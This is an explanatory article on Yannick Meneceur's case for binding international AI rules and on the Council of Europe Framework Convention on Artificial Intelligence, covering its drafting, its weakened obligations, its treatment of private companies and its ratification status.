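# Yannick Meneceur and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI

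## Meneceur's case for binding international rules

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate and a former official of the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states. In May 2020 he published *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), in which he argued for binding international and European rules on AI. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), a treaty whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention's effectiveness is disputed. States softened parts of the text during negotiations, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private sector activity to limit its effect.

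The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although every EU member state also belongs to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court in Strasbourg applies. Governments sit in its Committee of Ministers, which adopts treaties. National parliamentarians sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, which gives an opinion on draft treaties but cannot adopt them.

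### Charters, treaties and regulations

Meneceur's argument turns on the difference between kinds of rule, so it helps to have them straight first.

An ethics charter sets out principles that nobody is legally required to follow. In December 2018, for example, a Council of Europe body that works on the efficiency of courts adopted an ethical charter for AI in judicial systems. Its five principles include non-discrimination and keeping the user in control. A court that buys software that violates all five may damage its reputation, but the charter gives nobody a right to sue.

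A treaty binds the states that agree to it. They must bring their own law and practice into line with it, and in many countries it affects citizens and companies only after that national step. A framework convention is a looser kind of treaty that commits states to general principles and lets them choose the measures. The Convention's official commentary, the *Rapport explicatif de la Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), can help in reading the text but is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of it.

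An EU regulation applies directly to the people and firms it covers, without first being enacted in national law. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to Ho-Dac (2024), public and private organisations must gradually comply with it if they take part in supplying AI systems to the EU market or using them there. A treaty, by contrast, normally reaches a software company through the laws its government decides to enact.

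A state that signs a treaty declares support for it and should not undermine its purpose, but is not yet bound by its obligations. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, usually given after a vote in parliament. A state or organisation that ratifies the Convention becomes a Party, bound by it once it is in force. The Convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

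The distinction reconciles two descriptions of the Convention that look contradictory. The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* page calls it the first legally binding international instrument in the field. In December 2025, more than a year after the Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, the news service MLex reported in *Regulate AI to protect democracy, Council of Europe tells national parliaments* (2025) that it could become the first binding international regulation on AI if enough members ratified it. Both descriptions are fair because states wrote the text as binding law, but it binds none of them until enough have ratified it.

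Even reporters confuse signing the convention with ratifying it. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in European Interest, covered a European Parliament vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had already signed in September 2024. The vote was part of a later procedure, which began in June 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposition de décision du Conseil relative à la conclusion* (2025). "Conclusion" is the EU's term for its equivalent of ratification by a state.

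### A magistrate with a technical background

Meneceur trained as a systems analyst, handled criminal cases involving cybercrime and counterfeiting, and ran a large national IT project at the Ministry of Justice, according to the profile *Yannick Meneceur* on the French AI news site ActuIA. He then went to the Council of Europe, where he worked on comparisons of European judicial systems, specialised in digital transformation and AI regulation, and became a head of division. The OECD's *Yannick Meneceur* page lists him as an adviser at the Council of Europe, seconded from the French judiciary. His book won the Cercle Montesquieu prize in 2021.

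He has since returned to France as a justice inspector. According to his CV at the Université de Strasbourg, he also lectures there part-time, created the law and technology podcast *Les Temps Électriques*, and is writing a doctoral thesis at Paris-Saclay on the international and European regulation of AI.

Meneceur made the case for international rules while working for the Council of Europe, which makes such rules and produced the treaty in question. This is a reason to read him with some care, but hardly a reason to dismiss him, since someone who had seen treaty-making from inside would also know its limits. He was close to the preparatory work. In June 2020 he spoke in Strasbourg alongside Clementina Barbaro, co-secretary of CAHAI, the committee that studied the case for an AI treaty from 2019. The journal platform Cairn.info also lists her among his co-authors on its page *Yannick Meneceur*.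 None of these biographies lists a role for him in the negotiation, which a successor committee, the CAI, conducted from 2022 to 2024.

### From an ethics charter to a treaty

Meneceur supported an ethical charter for AI before he became a critic of charters. In 2018 he contributed a chapter to a book on civil procedure, titled (in translation) "Towards an indispensable European ethical charter of artificial intelligence". An article on the lessons of European AI ethics followed in March 2019, then the book in 2020. In May 2021 he published "Justice and artificial intelligence: trust will come from international regulation" in the law journal *Dalloz IP/IT*. Within three years he had gone from arguing that courts needed a charter to arguing that they needed law. It is unclear whether he would call this a change of mind. He may always have seen the charter as a first stage that could be ready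 while governments were still deciding what to do.

By then, the general argument that charters were not enough was widely shared in Strasbourg. In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) adopted a resolution on the democratic governance of AI. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument to govern AI*, the Assembly reasoned that principles private actors adopt voluntarily to regulate themselves are insufficient, so states should work towards a binding instrument. In a separate text, the Assembly recalled that it had wanted a convention open to non-member states as well, and called legal regulation necessary to avoid or reduce the risks to democracy and human rights. The Assembly's conclusion is the same as Meneceur's.

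The objection applies most strongly to charters that companies write for themselves, because the company that writes the rules also decides whether to follow them. A public body wrote the 2018 charter for the courts, so that part of the criticism does not apply to it, but the charter is still not binding. Suppose a judge relies on software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the defendant thinks the estimate is biased. He can cite the charter to argue that the court fell short of good practice, but to have the decision overturned he needs a rule that the court was obliged to follow.

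Existing treaties may already provide binding rules for AI. The right to a fair trial binds courts whether or not they use software, and the Council of Europe's existing treaties also cover personal data and social rights. Before anyone drafted an AI treaty, CAHAI therefore had to ask whether AI created specific problems that these treaties left open. The Council of Europe presents the Convention as a complement to existing standards, meant to fill any legal gaps that rapid technological change may produce. This is a more modest claim than saying that no law applied to AI before, and a better argument for a new treaty, though its strength depends on how large the gaps are.

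Meneceur's 2021 title presents trust as a result of regulation, whereas people in the technology industry often see law as slowing adoption. His view is plausible for courts in particular, since litigants cannot choose the court's software or take their case to a competitor. Whether people trust an AI system more when a treaty covers it is an empirical question, and a treaty of general principles that few litigants have heard of would be a weak test of it.

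ActuIA's *What regulation for artificial intelligence?* records a public discussion in June 2020 that suggests what Meneceur thought was at stake beyond the courtroom. The programme began with the determinism of numbers and a possible "State of the algorithms". In French this looks like a play on *État de droit*, the rule of law, and describes a state in which calculation has replaced legal rules. The speakers then discussed uses of AI in justice, policing, health and education, and finally how to regulate them while respecting the rule of law, democracy and human rights. These three values appear in the Convention's title and make up the Council of Europe's founding mandate.

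### Why the rules should be international

In July 2021 Meneceur published an article on the legal frameworks of intergovernmental organisations for regulating AI, and in 2022 a longer chapter on the Council of Europe's perspective, in a volume published by Bruylant. The chapter opens with the organisation's experience in regulating digital and other technologies. It then covers, in order, the work on algorithms and big data before 2019; CAHAI and the creation of the CAI; instruments for particular sectors; and coordination with other organisations, companies, universities and civil society. In that order, the sections amount to an argument from precedent, since the Council of Europe had regulated technology before and had already begun work on AI.

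There are precedents for a regional organisation writing rules that distant states adopt. At the first CAHAI meeting, in 2019, a Council of Europe speaker pointed to two treaties that apply directly to new technologies. According to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee on artificial intelligence*, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 64 states parties, many of them outside Europe, and 55 countries had ratified Convention 108 on data protection.

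The comparison with cybercrime makes the case look a little stronger than it is. States join the Budapest Convention because it helps their police obtain evidence from abroad, whereas a human rights treaty on AI mostly restrains the governments that join it, and possibly their industries. Convention 108, the closer parallel, dates from 1981 and took nearly four decades to reach 55 ratifications.

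The EU's AI Act offers another route to international rules, and Ho-Dac treats its influence beyond Europe as one of the Act's main stakes. If companies everywhere adapt their products to the EU market, a single regulation could shape practice worldwide without any negotiation with the United States or Japan. But other countries have no say in an EU regulation, and it places no duties on their governments even when their firms comply, whereas a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Meneceur called for both European and international rules, which suggests that he did not see the two routes as competitors.

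International rules on AI need an agreed definition of it. With a narrow definition, a government can keep an awkward system outside the rules by describing it as ordinary statistics, while a very broad one would cover spreadsheets. One section of the 2022 chapter deals with harmonising the definition between intergovernmental organisations. The same year, Meneceur co-wrote "Quatre nuances de régulation de l'intelligence artificielle" with Bilel Benbouzid and Nathalie Smuha. The article, published in the journal *Réseaux*, maps the conflicts over how to define and regulate AI.

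### The demands

Taken together, these texts yield a short list against which to measure the Convention:

- AI needs binding law, and ethics charters alone will not do (the 2020 book and the 2021 *Dalloz IP/IT* article).
- The law should be international as well as European (the same two texts).
- Human rights, democracy and the rule of law should be its foundation (the 2022 chapter).
- International organisations should work from a common definition of AI (the 2022 chapter, with "Quatre nuances" as background).
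- General rules for all AI should stand alongside specialised rules for particular sectors (the 2022 chapter).

Only the first two are full demands. The other three are inferred from how Meneceur described the Council of Europe's work and the problems he identified in it, and he might phrase them differently. The list has no entry for national security, and the chapter covers companies only in a section on cooperation with the private sector. On both points, the fair test is his first demand, that the rules should be binding.

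A sixth idea came too late to influence the treaty. In his book on generative AI and the legal professions, published in November 2024, Meneceur proposed a principle of minimisation and proportionality in the use of AI systems. LexisNexis' *Anticipez les mutations du droit avec l'IA générative* quotes the passage. His grounds are the risk of bias, energy consumption, and the habit of treating technology as the solution to everything. He advises anyone tempted by such a system to ask first why they want it, and only then to look for tasks where it adds real value. This goes further than most AI regulation, which takes the use of a system as given and sets rules to make it safe. However, he wrote it as guidance for lawyers, and it would be unfair to fault the Convention for omitting it.

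### His writing on the Convention

In 2025 the legal weekly *La Semaine Juridique* published Meneceur's study comparing the adopted treaty with the AI Act. Its title translates as "Guaranteeing human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of artificial intelligence", and its subtitle refers to the "crossed ambitions" of the two texts. A LexisNexis white paper draws on the study for the point that existing rules were hard to apply because the legal boundaries of AI had been vague, and that the notion of an "AI system", from the EU and the OECD, allows a clearer division of duties. That fits Meneceur's interest in definitions since 2022. The white paper neutrally describes the Convention as a common base of legal principles for developing and using AI.

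Meneceur is not known to have judged the Convention as a whole, favourably or not. His other 2025 article, in *Les Cahiers de la Justice*, is about AI in the justice system, which its subtitle calls an "approximation industry". Anyone who judges the treaty by his earlier demands is therefore drawing their own conclusion, which he may not share.

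## What the negotiation weakened and what still binds

Meneceur's first demand was for binding law. The Convention is formally binding, but how much it requires depends on its wording, which governments negotiated for about two years. Most of the duties became looser from draft to draft, several of them in the last three months of negotiations, while a few provisions became firmer.

### From proposals to treaty

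CAHAI ended its work in December 2021 with the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which recommended a binding treaty covering AI in every sector. The committee favoured a mix of duties on states and direct rights for individuals, including a right to human review of decisions that public authorities make with AI. It also proposed protecting whistleblowers and sorting AI systems into risk categories. It said states should be able to ban systems that posed an unacceptable risk, and named two kinds that might need attention: biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. It saw a ban as a last resort, for risks that no other feasible measure could reduce equally well.

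The CAI took over in 2022, and that June its chair proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). It was marked "restricted", but the civil liberties group Statewatch later published it. Hoxtell, whose account rests on interviews, reports that European Commission officials held back the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023. They started from another text by the chair, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January.

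On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft from the committee's second reading. The CAI finalised the text at its March 2024 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Parliamentary Assembly received the text for an opinion as the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

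### Who negotiated, and what they wanted

The 46 member states could vote in the negotiation, while eleven other states took part without a vote: seven from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. The Council of Europe's official commentary, the *Explanatory Report* (2024), adds that 68 representatives of civil society and industry participated as observers.

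Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence zero draft* gives a less flattering account, reporting during the drafting that the committee had excluded civil society organisations at the request of the United States. The two accounts may be compatible, since an observer can have a seat in a committee and still be absent when states settle the wording. Hoxtell, too, concludes that restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy.

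The United States had no vote, yet Hoxtell finds that it and the Commission dominated the negotiations. The United States probably had this influence because everyone wanted its signature. The Biden administration hoped for common ground among democracies on how governments should use AI, which would also help in the rivalry with China. But Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the administration could act only within existing law. American negotiators therefore pushed for high-level principles and for a treaty limited to public uses of AI. (The next section covers the dispute over companies.) Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility.

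The Commission was negotiating the treaty while the EU was still legislating on the AI Act. It needed a treaty that did not contradict the Act, and it hoped to spread the Act's approach abroad. It could accept less precise wording because EU officials knew that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty and that a loose treaty would not weaken the Act. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU members also preferred a treaty with many members to a more ambitious one. Governments that would soon have the strictest rules at home therefore had little reason to insist on strict rules in the treaty. That left civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch as the main advocates of enforceable rights and explicit prohibitions.

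### How the wording changed

*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the adopted text with an introduction. Rotenberg took part in the drafting as a member of both committees. The table shows the adopted text beside the two drafts from 2023.

| Subject | January 2023 | December 2023 | Adopted, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | "take the necessary measures in its domestic legislation" | "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" | Same as December |
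| Bans | "provide for the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban" | "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" | "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" |
| Human review | "a right to human review of the decisions" | "Recognising the importance of human review" | Not in the text |
| Health and environment | "preserve public health and the environment" | "preserve health", with the environment still in dispute | Preamble only |

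States had never agreed to some of what later disappeared from these drafts. The January text was the chair's proposal. The December text had square brackets around the many passages that states had not settled, including the whole article on risk management and its provision on bans.

The general duty in the January draft would have required a state to act through its legislation. The adopted text lets a state "adopt or maintain" measures of any suitable kind, and the explanatory report confirms that applying existing laws can be enough. This is sensible for a country with good laws, but a country with poor ones can also claim that they suffice, leaving others to show otherwise. The adopted text also omits CAHAI's idea of direct rights for individuals. According to the explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights, and the treaty's purpose is to make states apply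 their existing obligations to AI.

The negotiation also weakened individual articles. The December draft contained a bracketed duty to ensure "adequate safety, security, accuracy" and other qualities throughout a system's life. Under the adopted Article 12, each Party takes measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security.

The negotiation also strengthened some provisions. States had considered requiring only measures that "seek" to ensure accountability for harm, but they dropped that weaker wording. Article 16 lists what a state's risk management must contain, such as monitoring and documentation. The March 2024 text used "should" for this list, but in the last two months before adoption states replaced it with "shall" throughout, which turned the recommendations into obligations.

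Neither 2023 draft itself prohibited any use of AI, but both would have required each state to have some legal means of imposing a ban. The adopted Article 16 requires a state to assess whether a ban or another measure is needed for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the explanatory report, the state decides both whether a use is incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. A government that considers social scoring, finds it acceptable and does nothing has probably complied. Rotenberg writes that the Convention "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems", which is a generous reading, since Article 16 requires only an assessment.

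**Remedies.** Suppose a welfare office cuts a woman's benefits based on a software recommendation. Under the January draft, her state would have had to guarantee that a human reviewed the decision. Under the adopted Article 14, she must be able to complain to a competent authority. If the software could significantly affect human rights, she must also be able to get enough information to contest the decision, but her state decides what counts as significant. Human review now appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of an effective safeguard.

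Article 14 also requires a Party to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". This changes little for European states, because the European Convention on Human Rights already obliges them to provide an effective remedy. The qualification could matter more for a Party from outside Europe that has accepted fewer obligations. Still, the duty to give people usable information was worth keeping, because few people can challenge a decision if they do not know that software played a part in it.

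Both 2023 drafts had an article on health and the environment, but it was removed between December and March. The preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to health and the environment, and the explanatory report says that risk assessments can take the environment into account where appropriate. Neither creates a duty. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published by the digital rights network EDRi, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) counts this among the convention's main flaws. It notes that a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly had proposed amendments and that UN human rights officials had made similar points. However, CAHAI had never asked for such an article. Its paper recommended only that the treaty deal with sustainability "in a suitable manner".

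By March 2024, the text also no longer included whistleblower protection, which CAHAI had asked for, and several provisions had been added. The adopted text requires Parties to report on implementation, which the December draft did not. States also added a condition that Parties may apply other agreements among themselves only if these are consistent with the Convention's purpose. Finally, they allowed federal states to limit their commitment so that it fully covers only the central government, which informs the regions about the Convention and encourages them to act on it. This is the only reservation the treaty allows.

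### What a Party has to do

Once the Convention is in force, most of its binding effect comes from four obligations. A Party must have measures that give effect to the treaty's principles, including transparency, privacy and equality. It must run a system for identifying and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also have an oversight body and report to the other Parties.

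Of these, oversight (Article 26) has the most potential. Each Party must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This is wider than the January 2023 draft, whose supervisory authorities would mainly have checked risk assessments. A state can give the task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority or an equality body. The explanatory report even accepts oversight functions inside government bodies, provided that they keep enough distance from the executive and the legislature. The effect will therefore differ between countries. Oversight could make the treaty's principles matter in daily administration if it is done by a well-funded regulator with a power to inspect, but not if it is left to a three-person office in a ministry.

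Under Article 24, a Party sends its first report within two years of joining and further reports periodically. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties (Article 23), where every Party is represented. The Conference decides the form of the reports, discusses problems and can recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, although Parties should take them into account in good faith. The treaty does not fix how often the Conference meets. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

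No international court or independent international body can enforce the Convention. The Conference consists of the governments whose conduct is in question, and it cannot impose penalties. If two Parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or choose other peaceful means. The January 2023 draft mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only where the states concerned agreed. They can still agree to use either, so removing the reference changed little. A Party can withdraw on a little over three months' notice.

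Individuals have no international complaint procedure under the Convention either. Someone whose rights an AI system has violated can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but the case would rest on the European Convention on Human Rights, as before. The court sometimes looks to other treaties when it interprets the European Convention, so the AI Convention may gain some influence there over time. National courts are the more likely route, and what they can do depends on the laws each state already has or passes.

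### A declaration with signatures?

Civil society groups warned during the negotiations that without enforceable rights the treaty would become, in Hoxtell's paraphrase, "a declaration of principles with little binding force". After its adoption, ECNL complained that imprecise language raised doubts about legal certainty and enforceability. The changes in the drafts support much of this criticism. A breach of Article 12, for example, would be hard to prove because the article refers to measures "as appropriate" that "could include" certain requirements.

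The treaty binds states more than a declaration would. It requires them to appoint an independent overseer and report to other governments every few years, and these duties are specific enough for anyone to see whether a state has met them. Critics who call the treaty a declaration have a stronger case about its principles, which oblige states to act but leave open how much they must do.

Defenders of the text reply that general rules last longer. The Council of Europe describes the Convention as essentially technology-neutral so that it will "stand the test of time". The definition of AI, for example, should now need less updating. In January 2023 it listed functions such as translation and image recognition, whereas the adopted version covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. But the argument is a weak defence of the cuts. A right to human review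 and protection for whistleblowers do not go out of date when the technology changes, and States removed them for other reasons.

The better defence of the loose wording is that it attracts more states. Hoxtell partly agrees, arguing that the compromises probably made the treaty less effective but also more accessible and adaptable. A framework convention can also start with principles and gain detail later, and the preamble to this one foresees further instruments on specific issues. That will not be quick, because an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. Whether the compromises were worthwhile depends mainly on who joins.

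### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are the EU, fifteen of the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five states from other continents: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Rotenberg gives a higher figure, 37 for January 2025, because he counts the EU's signature as 27.

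Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

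The EU counts towards the five ratifications that Article 30 requires, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three members. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Even if all four had ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not have bound anyone before April 2027.

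A slow start is not unusual for a treaty. Convention 108, the 1981 data protection treaty, entered into force only in 1985. It would be unfair to call the AI treaty a failure after little more than two years. It will enter into force if three small European states and one other signatory ratify it.

Negotiators loosened the text largely to bring in the United States and the states that sided with it. The concession had some effect, since the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have all signed. But none of them has ratified, and the US administration that negotiated the text has left office. Only the EU has ratified so far. Its own AI Act is more detailed than the treaty, and it had the least to change.

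## How far the treaty covers private companies

The Convention nearly lost several signatories in a dispute over how far it should cover private companies. Under the compromise, Article 3(1), governments must apply the whole Convention to their own use of AI. They must also address the risks that companies create, but they can choose how.

### The wording of Article 3(1)

The article covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It divides these activities by who carries them out.

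Under paragraph (a), each Party must apply the Convention to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines public authorities to include public bodies at every level, from a town council to a supranational organisation, and private persons while they exercise official powers. Paragraph (a) also covers a company when it works on a government contract or otherwise provides a public service. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that "acting on behalf" of the state could be contentious, because it depends on what counts as a public power. A firm that runs a benefits system for a ministry is clearly covered, but a private school that follows the national curriculum is a harder case.

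Paragraph (b) covers all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It must also file a declaration stating whether it intends to do so by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Chapters II to VI contain most of the treaty's substance, including the principles, the remedies and the rules on risk management.

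A Party may choose how to address the risks from private companies' AI activities, but it breaches the treaty if it does nothing. According to the explanatory report, it must take measures against the risks, not just acknowledge them, although voluntary measures can be enough. A government could rely on official guidance or an industry code, provided that this addressed the risks.

Article 3(1) sets no default for companies outside paragraph (a). A Party can decline to apply Chapters II to VI to them but cannot exempt them altogether. Commentators often call the clause an opt-out, which usually means that a treaty applies to companies by default and a state can exempt them. The term is accurate here only for Chapters II to VI. Hoxtell's reference to exemptions for most private sector activity therefore overstates the wording, but it may still prove right about the effect, since a Party that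 chooses weak voluntary measures will change little for its companies.

A Party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulated the private sector more. But a Party that chose full application can also retreat from it later.

### One hiring program, four users

Suppose a program ranks job applicants and tends to place women below equally qualified men. The state's obligations under the treaty depend on who uses the program.

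| User of the program | Part of Article 3(1) | The state's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | (a) | Apply the Convention, including its rules on equality, risk management and complaints |
| A recruitment agency working for the ministry | (a) | The same |
| A bank, in a Party that applies the Convention in full | (b), first option | Apply the same principles and obligations to the bank's use of the program |
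| A bank, in a Party that chose other measures | (b), second option | Address the risk of discrimination by means of its own choosing |

The agency's screening of applicants comes under paragraph (a) when it works for the ministry and under paragraph (b) when it works for the bank, even if it does both on the same day.

The treaty binds states, not employers, so the bank's duties come from national rules. In a Party that applies the Convention in full, those rules might entitle a rejected applicant to enough information about the ranking to contest it. In a Party that chose other measures, the banks might have signed a code promising to test such programs for bias. The applicant could still sue under that country's ordinary discrimination law, but she might never learn that a program had ranked her.

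The difference between the two banks may be smaller than it appears in the table. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and the explanatory report allows a Party to use non-binding measures even where the Convention applies in full. The clearest difference is that a government choosing the first option must show what it has done about each principle and safeguard, while one choosing the second can point to its handling of the risks as a whole.

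### From full coverage to a choice

The chair's first drafts applied regardless of whether activities were "undertaken by public or private actors". Stoyanova reads their use of the terms "AI provider" and "AI user" as an attempt to regulate companies directly. The working draft of July 2023 no longer used either term.

By then the United States had proposed a much narrower treaty. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv article from June 2023, quoted the proposed text, which covered only AI systems designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party". A state could include its companies by making a declaration. The article pointed out that this opt-in had a political advantage, since a government that never opts in avoids much of the embarrassment of announcing that it is opting out of a human rights treaty.

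The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December contained three options:

- Option A applied the Convention to all activities within its scope, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and entities acting for them. For other private entities, each Party would "take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but a separate provision let Parties address risks from private entities "progressively".

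The adopted clause resembles Option B most closely. It omits "progressively", so a Party has less excuse for putting off its duty towards the private sector. But under Option B, states were expected to work towards realising the Convention itself in the private sector, whereas the adopted text lets them address the risks in some other way.

The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors by default, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. The Commission later offered a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations. The committee's meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty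 that applied to companies.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, urged US Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose special treatment for companies. Three technology industry groups responded with a letter asking him not to support binding requirements for the private sector. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* records their fear that the United States would surrender regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". That fear was exaggerated, since the treaty would bind the United States only if the country ratified it.

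On 5 March some ninety organisations, from Access Now to the European Broadcasting Union, signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). They asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and warned that proposals to let states exclude companies entirely would give those companies a "blank check". The final clause does not allow a complete exclusion, but it falls well short of equal coverage.

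States settled the wording in a closed drafting group. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks as the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, could attend the plenary meetings but not this group. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the compromise reached the plenary too late for meaningful discussion. She had supported Option A but would also have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, which was among the proposals before the last meeting, because it would have kept companies covered by default. She would have preferred that proposal to the clause that replaced it, which people now call an opt-out although it is not a real one.

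### The Parliamentary Assembly's objection

In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously adopted an opinion based on her report. The Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. It argued that, because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, treating them differently "creates a significant loophole".

Ævarsdóttir's committee gave two legal reasons. If each state defines its own approach, nobody can predict what the treaty requires of companies in each country. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions added that a state might rely on non-binding regulation, and considered this an important gap in protection.

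The Assembly proposed amendments on several other subjects but none on this one, because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise. It asked Council of Europe members to choose full application when they ratify, and it hoped that the Conference of the Parties would press other states to do more over time. Under the compromise, states must include what they do about private actors in their regular reports to the Conference. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules on companies, also had hopes for the Conference, because similar committees had helped the organisation's data protection and cybercrime treaties become global benchmarks. But the Conference cannot order a state to change its declaration.

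Stoyanova's analysis makes the loophole look narrower. She argues that paragraph (b) places positive obligations on states, which means they must protect people from rights violations by others as well as avoid committing their own. These obligations include taking measures to prevent harm. The European Convention on Human Rights already reaches private companies indirectly in the same way, and the explanatory report confirms that a Party cannot use paragraph (b) to limit its existing human rights obligations. A European government that ignored discriminatory hiring software could therefore face a case in Strasbourg regardless of its declaration.

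This answer works well for Europe, but less well for people in the United States or Japan, who cannot take a case to the Strasbourg court. Even in Europe such cases are hard to win. Stoyanova notes that harm alone does not prove a state breached human rights law, because courts also ask what the state knew and whether it could reasonably have been expected to act. If there were detailed rules for companies, an applicant would not have to argue much of this.

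Defenders of the compromise can also argue that a stricter clause would have driven away the observer states. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* calls it necessary to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* warned that the treaty would lose power and reach without their signatures. The threat in January makes this credible, and the United States is home to many of the companies in question.

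However, keeping these states on board did not require the same flexibility for everyone. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to Blinken suggesting that the United States take an exception for itself if its domestic law was the problem, rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. An opt-out would have allowed this. Perhaps the Americans would still have refused, especially if the opt-out had come with conditions and a time limit. The negotiating positions remain confidential, so it is hard to know how much the Commission could have gained by holding out.

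### The declarations so far

After the treaty's adoption, the Forum on Information and Democracy joined the Assembly in calling on signatories to apply it to the private sector, in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024). By mid-2026, only three signatories had filed declarations about this, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The others still have time, since a state can wait until it ratifies the treaty to file.

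When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. In May 2025 Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, chose "other appropriate measures", the option the Assembly had urged members to avoid. Its declaration repeats the clause's wording but names no measures. The choice may be temporary, because Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and the AI Act would apply there if it joined.

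The EU filed its declaration when it ratified the treaty in May 2026, using the wording in the *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). Under the declaration, the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and other EU law may contribute. This gives companies no new duties, because the AI Act already applies to them, but it turns the EU's own policy into a commitment to other Parties. If the EU later repealed large parts of the Act, it would have to meet that commitment through other rules or amend the declaration.

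The AI Act and the Convention do not match exactly. The Convention covers the whole life of an AI system, but the declaration refers to companies that place systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. A European firm that develops a system only for export seems to fall outside that wording.

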